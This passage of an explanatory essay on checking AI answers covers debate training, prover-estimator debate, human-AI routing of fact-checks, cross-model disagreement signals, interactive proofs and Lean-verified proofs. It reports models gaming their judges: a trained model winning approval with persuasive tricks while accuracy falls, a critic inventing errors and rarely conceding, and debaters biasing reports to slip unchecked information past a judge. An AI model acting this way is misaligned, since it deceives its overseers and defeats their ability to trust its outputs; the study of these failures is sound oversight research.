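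With answers only, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy and the judge's correlation with the truth both fell. The model had learned to win approval with persuasive tricks unrelated to the mathematics. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for answers only and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training with known answers, although this is only about 2 percentage points.

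The lasting accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

Adding a rebuttal gave no benefit with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to 50 words. The weakened judge's correlation held up best with a critique and rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with answers only. With the rebuttal, the model trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained under the normal judge with a critique. This may explain why Elasky and colleagues found no use for rebuttals in their successful pairs, where the judges already did their own checking.

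But the critic didn't become honest. Some of its prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded more when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded. Against the weakened judge, it often made up errors. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the model's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

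Another test suggests that the judge limited what the critic could achieve. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So a critic may learn to recognise a mistake long before it can convince a weak judge that the mistake is there.

Debate training was also slower. Only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. The experiments covered only mathematics, where a solution has a definite final answer. Nobody yet knows whether the benefit would extend to questions that depend on interpretation, where a judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

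### Reducing a large claim to one disputed step

As the prime-counting example showed, the kind of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed can settle a very large claim by checking a small part of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an even simpler version:

1. One debater writes out every step of the reasoning.
2. The opponent points to one step that they say is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. If it is wrong, the opponent wins. Otherwise the first debater wins.

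An opponent who can find a mistake in the reasoning will always win, but any objection to correct reasoning will fail. The judge does the same amount of work however long the argument is.

Writing out every step can take far too long, so other versions of debate let the debaters expand only the part they disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the function through, and the critic disputes only one step, which uses a shared library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company's servers run a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the servers run.

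*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the debate transcript the judge has to inspect. It concludes that this number can be very small even for complex tasks. But the judge's effort is only part of the work, because the honest debater still has to find the mistake.

### When neither side can find the flaw

A quick test can show that a large number is not prime, even when nobody can find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number, the product of two very large primes, is prime. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number. If the opponent guesses a range, the debater can divide it into ten smaller ones.

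This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which also caused trouble in the physics debates mentioned earlier. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* why it is harder to recognise in those debates than in the factoring example. The judge sees a long argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably contains a mistake somewhere. This can look exactly the same as a dishonest debater attacking an honest argument.

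Random checks don't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something without being able to break that confidence down into steps a layperson could check.

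Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate* to avoid part of the problem. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, as before. The estimator gives the probability that each is true, rather than having to say which one is false. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

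In the factoring example, the estimator could give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. For simplicity, suppose the judge can check one range directly. If the prover bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the range contains no factor and loses 0.9 when it does. Nine of the ten ranges contain no factor, so a prover that doesn't know which claim is false gains nothing on average. If all ten claims were true, the same bet would gain 0.1 every time.

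The weakness is that an honest prover may also gain very little. When all ten smaller claims must be true, an estimator can reject the whole argument even if it gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. With 100 such claims, it can do so even if it gives each a 99% chance. The honest prover can then win only 0.01 by correcting one of these estimates, and the guaranteed reward shrinks further with each additional level of the debate.

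The method therefore works best for arguments that still hold when one piece fails, a property the paper calls *stability*. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. An estimator has to doubt each favourable study by 25% to overturn this claim, which gives an honest prover much more to correct.

The proof also assumes that the honest prover can answer all the smaller claims in its argument, that the estimator can use somewhat more computation than the prover, and that people judge the final claims correctly. Training also has to find the strategies the theory describes, and no proof can guarantee that for a real language model. If the prover can't find a stable argument made of claims it can answer, the method may reject a true conclusion, but a dishonest prover still has no reliable way to win. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues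 corrected an error in the main theorem that concerned the definition of stability.

### Side effects of a correct verdict, and errors in training

Even if debates always ended in the right verdict, the debaters would have some freedom over what else the judge learned. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows this in a mathematical model. One debater reports a probability in each round, and the opponent can challenge reports that are too far from the truth. The debater can bias each report slightly without changing who wins, and can use these biases to convey information about a different question. The total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

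For example, a debate might correctly establish that a drug works, while the debater's choice of evidence leaves the judge with a poor opinion of a competing drug. The judge should treat the opinion of the competing drug as unchecked. The paper proposes looking for biases that persist over several rounds. This would limit the strategy without eliminating it, and would take more effort from the judge. The result shows that the strategy is possible, but not how often trained models would use it.

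*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* raises a more basic problem, which is that most earlier theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge will rule on any argument. Models in training have to learn this from the verdicts. The paper proves that in some cases, two debaters who compete will never learn to give the right answers, while two who cooperate to learn from the judge will do so after a limited number of mistakes. Competition can therefore be a poor way to train a model even if it is a good way to check an answer.

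Occasional wrong verdicts can also do more damage in debate than in ordinary training. When a model learns from labelled examples, the harm from *k* wrong labels can be limited to about *k* extra mistakes, plus a smaller term. For debate, the paper constructs problems that a model can learn after *d* mistakes if the judge is perfect. With *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes on these problems grows in proportion to *d* times *k*. These are worst cases, and the judge in the Gemini experiment made many errors without ruining the training. Still, a developer can't assume that a judge with a 1% error rate will produce a model with an error rate of only 1%.

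## Deciding when to accept an answer you cannot check

A person who has a model's answer about a contract or a diagnosis has to decide what to do with it, and has five options:

| Choice | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accept the model's answer | A measured accuracy on similar questions, and mistakes cheap enough to live with |
| Follow the judge | A judge who is more accurate than the model on these questions |
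| Send only some answers to the judge | A signal that picks out the questions on which the judge does better |
| Use another kind of check | A test whose result doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds |
| Abstain | The ability to wait, or to do without an answer |

Sending only some answers to the judge can do better than either accepting everything or always following the judge.

### Letting people decide only where the model is unsure

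Jain and colleagues tested such a division of work at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The AI's rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs agreed, the confidence was 61%.

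The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.) But the AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, and on those it scored only 60.5%, while people scored 71.3%. The researchers therefore used the people's votes on the 280 sentences and the AI's ratings on the rest:

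1. The AI got about 1,682 of all 1,918 sentences right.
2. About 169 of those were among the 280 doubtful ones, so it got about 1,513 of the other 1,638 right, or 92%.
3. People got about 200 of the 280 right.
4. The combined total is 1,513 + 200 = 1,713, which is 89.3% of 1,918.

The combination produced about 31 more correct ratings than the AI alone. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour, the 280 sentences took roughly 60 hours of work, or two hours for each extra correct rating. That is a lot of work, but having people rate everything would have taken nearly seven times as many hours and produced a worse result.

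Routing worked here because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were hard for the AI. If the same sentences had been equally hard for both, routing would not have helped.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to make the result look better than it is. A range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone, and the 62% threshold worked again with a later set of human ratings. But the sentences and the AI's ratings were the same both times, so the method still needs to be tested on new sentences.

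### Helping people with the doubtful answers

The researchers next asked whether the AI could help people with these 280 sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. They compared ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two complete AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. These are the results for five of the groups:

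| What people saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing AI outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

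(The 45% follows from the other figures in that row.)

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict made them much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence didn't prevent this. People also relied too heavily on the AI when they saw only its verdict and confidence. Every version carried a warning that the material could be misleading, so warnings are not enough to prevent over-reliance. A bonus for accuracy equal to an hour's pay didn't reduce it either.

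Only the quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. That result could be luck, since it was one success at *p* = 0.023 among nine comparisons, but Parrish and colleagues had also found that quotations helped while arguments added nothing. The group that saw two opposing outputs had twice as much to read as any other group, and may have ignored it.

Jain and colleagues then repeated the version with quotations with 264 people to get enough votes per sentence. The participants' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, or about 237. Adding the AI's 1,513 correct ratings gives about 1,750 correct ratings in total, which is consistent with the 91.3% accuracy the paper reports for people and AI combined.

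Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due to practice rather than the quotations. The second figure came from a study open to everyone who had taken part in the earlier ones, so many of these people had more practice. A third wave of experiments suggests that practice mattered. By then, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining people's votes with the AI's ratings gave 90.3% accuracy when they worked without help and 90.5% when they saw quotations, a negligible difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

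Perhaps practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, but the researchers didn't test that explanation. A company that adopts a display because it helped new reviewers should test it again a few months later. Routing held up better than any of the displays, because it beat the AI alone with both new and practised raters.

### Why teams usually fall short of their better member

Most attempts to combine people with AI do worse than this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks that were scored differently. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

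The team outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

The pattern appears in one of the experiments, where the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. This would explain why using an AI's help, rather than simply accepting its answers, benefits people least on the questions they find hardest to judge.

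In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams beat their better member by 0.22 on average, but with so few experiments, this could be due to chance.

The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract 1,955 comparisons. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better member alone, by 0.35. Teams that divided up the work did better, although those studies may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have made undetected errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

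Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The other 91% could show that AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done as well without them.

### Other signs that an answer may be wrong

Routing requires a measure of uncertainty. The easiest to get is the model's stated confidence, but "90% sure" is useful only if someone has checked that about 90% of such answers are right. The confidence in the DeepMind study came from repeated runs instead. Repetition can expose mistakes that vary between runs, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

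A second model can catch some of those consistent mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compares several ways of using one. Its main proposal is to run the first model's answer through the second model and measure how improbable each word is according to the second model's predictions. The paper also measures how uncertain the second model is about each next word.

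They scored each signal by how often it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The tasks were the MMLU exam questions, trivia questions with and without a text to consult, and school mathematics problems:

| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with text | Trivia without text | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a second model if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
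| Second model's surprise at the words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model's uncertainty at those points | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Ask a second model the question and compare answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Ask the first model ten times and measure the spread | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Asking the second model to grade the answer was barely better than guessing on most tasks. Asking it the original question and comparing the two answers was the best method on three tasks and nearly the best on the fourth. The surprise measure takes much less computation, which matters to a company monitoring millions of answers, but someone with one important question can easily get a second answer.

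The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the second model was always at least as accurate as the first. Someone using the best available model can't easily find a better one to check it. The signals also fail when both models lack the same knowledge. When Qwen checked Mistral's trivia answers and the two were almost equally accurate, the surprise measure scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's uncertainty about its own answers scored 0.85.

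Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 813 answers, of which only 3 are wrong. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.42, the average that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found between leading models from different companies, and that when both are wrong they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, as in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. They then agree on about 877 answers, of which 29 are wrong. Agreement still makes an answer safer, since the error rate falls from 10% to about 3%, but it would fall to about 0.4% if their mistakes were unrelated.

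#### Questioning the model

A person can also challenge a model's answer and see whether it holds up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* simulated this with pairs of models. One model gave an answer, and the other challenged the weakest part of its argument until ready to accept or reject the answer. The researchers then looked at the answers that the second model accepted and the first had never changed.

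On 198 graduate-level science questions, passing another model's questioning was a good sign that an answer was right for two of the three pairs of models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94% of the answers that passed were right, compared with 51% of the rest. For GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, the figures were 98% and 63%. For the third pair, both Gemini models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

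Questioning worked less well on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers and only 25% of its right ones, so its approval gave a user no reason to trust an answer. In a stronger pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 and did better, accepting 37% of wrong answers and 73.5% of right ones. Some of the answers marked wrong were probably right, because the exam's answer key contains errors. The most likely explanation for Haiku's failure is still that it didn't know enough to ask a useful question, and a person outside the field would often know too little as well.

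### Treating a conversation as a proof

The paper's main proposal is a stricter kind of questioning called an *interactive proof*. A weak verifier asks a powerful prover questions designed so that a false claim is likely to fail. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or understand how it found the answer.

The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. The new version allows for human error and needs two numbers for each round. One is *q*, the highest probability with which a false claim can pass a check that the person carries out properly. The other is *c*, the lowest probability that the person does carry it out properly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person bungles, so its chance of surviving a round is at most

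1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person multiplies these limits together as checks pass, and accepts the answer once the product is below the risk they are willing to take. If any check fails, they reject the answer.

Checking a matrix multiplication is a good example. Suppose a model multiplies a matrix *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix *B* with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and outputs a product *C* with rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). The 13 should be 12.

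To test *C*, the person draws a random pair of zeros and ones, say (0, 1). Multiplying *B* by this pair gives (0, 3), and multiplying *A* by (0, 3) gives (6, 12). Multiplying *C* by the original pair should also give (6, 12), but it gives (6, 13), so *C* fails the check. The pair (1, 1) would also have exposed the mistake, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) would not. For a wrong product of any size, at least half of the possible draws expose it, so *q* is 0.5. The check saves a lot of work on bigger matrices. For a 20-by-20 product, one check takes 2,340 multiplications and additions, compared with 15,600 to work out the product.

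If the person does each check properly 98% of the time, a wrong product survives a round with probability at most 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. Assuming that the model supplies everything the person asks for, the limits are:

| Checks required | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a right product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 51% | At least 98% |
| 4 | At most 6.8% | At least 92% |
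| 5 | At most 3.5% | At least 90% |
| 6 | At most 1.8% | At least 89% |

Someone who wants to accept no more than 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones should require exactly five checks. More checks aren't always better, because each one is another chance for the person to make a mistake and reject a right answer.

The guarantee holds however cleverly the model answers, but only if *q* and *c* are correct. Nobody has yet measured *c* for people doing such checks, and *q* is unknown for most questions people ask a chatbot. For example, "Are you sure?" may produce a useful reply, but no one knows how often a false claim would survive it, so it does not count in this system.

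Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and it breaks one of them. Checking one requirement at random has a 1% chance of testing the broken one. If the organiser gets each check right 90% of the time, it takes 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Over that many checks, the organiser would almost certainly have rejected a good schedule by mistake. Going through all 100 requirements once and rechecking any that seem broken would be far better.

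### When a computer can check every step

Sometimes nobody has to judge the argument. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and no person could read it all. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day.

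Lean's *kernel* is a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel works by strict logical rules and has little in common with the statistical model that wrote the proof.

People still have to inspect the statement being proved, because the kernel can't. If someone had defined the problem to cover only the first billion cases, a valid proof could have passed every check and left the real question open. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that same statement. The proof used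 only Lean's three standard axioms, with no added assumptions.

They also have to inspect the checker, because Lean has had bugs. Several separately written programs accepted the proof, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers ran the checks on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

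This lets people examine a few definitions and some small programs instead of 17 million lines. It doesn't help them understand the proof, and Alpöge admits to not having mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. But someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the result.

Very few questions allow this kind of computer check. Anthropic, describing its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, says that only a tiny fraction of mathematics exists in formal form. Outside mathematics, the premises are usually the difficulty. A computer could confirm that a diagnosis follows from a list of symptoms and medical rules, but a person would still have to decide whether the list was complete and the rules were true. No one has a formal definition of humbleness that would settle the question about Si Pond.

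You can often check part of an answer even when you cannot check all of it. A program can redo the arithmetic in a financial report or run the tests on a piece of code, which leaves you more time for the parts that need judgment.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

As models make fewer mistakes, reviewers find fewer errors for the same effort. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and the earlier judge, who accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, reviews 400 of its answers. The judge will reject 99 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so anyone who follows up these rejections will find nothing wrong 97% of the time.

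A reviewer in that position can easily start to treat every alarm as false. *Counting the Bandages* argued that a long run of correct answers can also lead people to overrate the model and check it less. The reviewer's trust may be justified on average, but it does the most damage on the one answer in 100 that needed a proper look.

Laboratory experiments may overstate how well people catch errors in everyday reviewing. A quarter of the model's original answers were wrong in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, and half of the consultants at New York University were defending wrong answers. Judges in such tests expect mistakes and see them often. They could accept a much larger share of wrong answers when almost every answer they see is right.

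One remedy is for the manager to mix known mistakes into the reviewer's normal work without saying which they are. If a reviewer checks 400 answers a week and about 4 are wrong, adding 20 of the model's past mistakes each week raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to nearly 6%. After five weeks, the manager also has 100 known mistakes for measuring the false acceptance rate. The manager has to remove the planted answers before anyone acts on them.

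### Choosing by cost

How much checking an answer deserves depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $2,000 if someone acts on it, and that an expert who always finds the right answer charges $150. The model is right 90% of the time on two-option questions, and the judge again accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. The average cost per answer, before paying the judge, is:

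| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Follow the judge, switching to the other option after a rejection | $500 |
| Accept every answer | $200 |
| Send every answer to the expert | $150 |
| Accept what the judge accepts and send the rest to the expert | $95 |

The judge is bad at making the final decision here, but using it as a filter is worth up to $55 per answer. If the model is right 99% of the time, accepting everything costs only $20 per answer while filtering costs $43, so the judge is better used for something else. If a mistake costs $20,000 rather than $2,000, accepting everything costs $200 per answer and filtering costs $88, so the filter is worth using again.

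When there is no expert to ask, the alternative to acting on an answer is to abstain. A rejected answer from the 90% model has a 25% chance of being wrong, so if a mistake costs $2,000, acting on the answer has an expected loss of $500. Abstaining is better if waiting or doing without an answer costs less than that. If a mistake would be irreversible, expected loss is a poor guide, and the person should insist on an independent check or abstain.

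Someone who has to make such decisions regularly can work through them in this order:

1. Look for a test that settles the question without anyone's opinion, such as a calculation, a search for a quotation or a formal proof. Make sure that it tests the question that was actually asked.
2. Estimate the cost of acting on a wrong answer, of asking an expert and of having no answer.
3. Measure the model's accuracy and the judge's two acceptance rates on similar questions with trusted answers.
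4. Pick a signal of doubt, such as disagreement between repeated runs or with another company's model. Set the threshold on one group of questions and test it on another.
5. Give the judge the doubtful answers with quotations from the sources, and hold back the model's verdict and reasoning at first.
6. Compare the expected costs of accepting the answer, paying for an expert and abstaining, and choose the cheapest.
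7. Repeat the measurements when the model or the display changes, and after the judges have had some months of practice.

A person with a single question can't do most of this, but they can ask a second model without showing it the first answer, open the source behind the claim that matters most, and consider what would happen if the answer were wrong. If a mistake would be serious and either the models disagree or the source doesn't support the claim, they should find an expert or wait.
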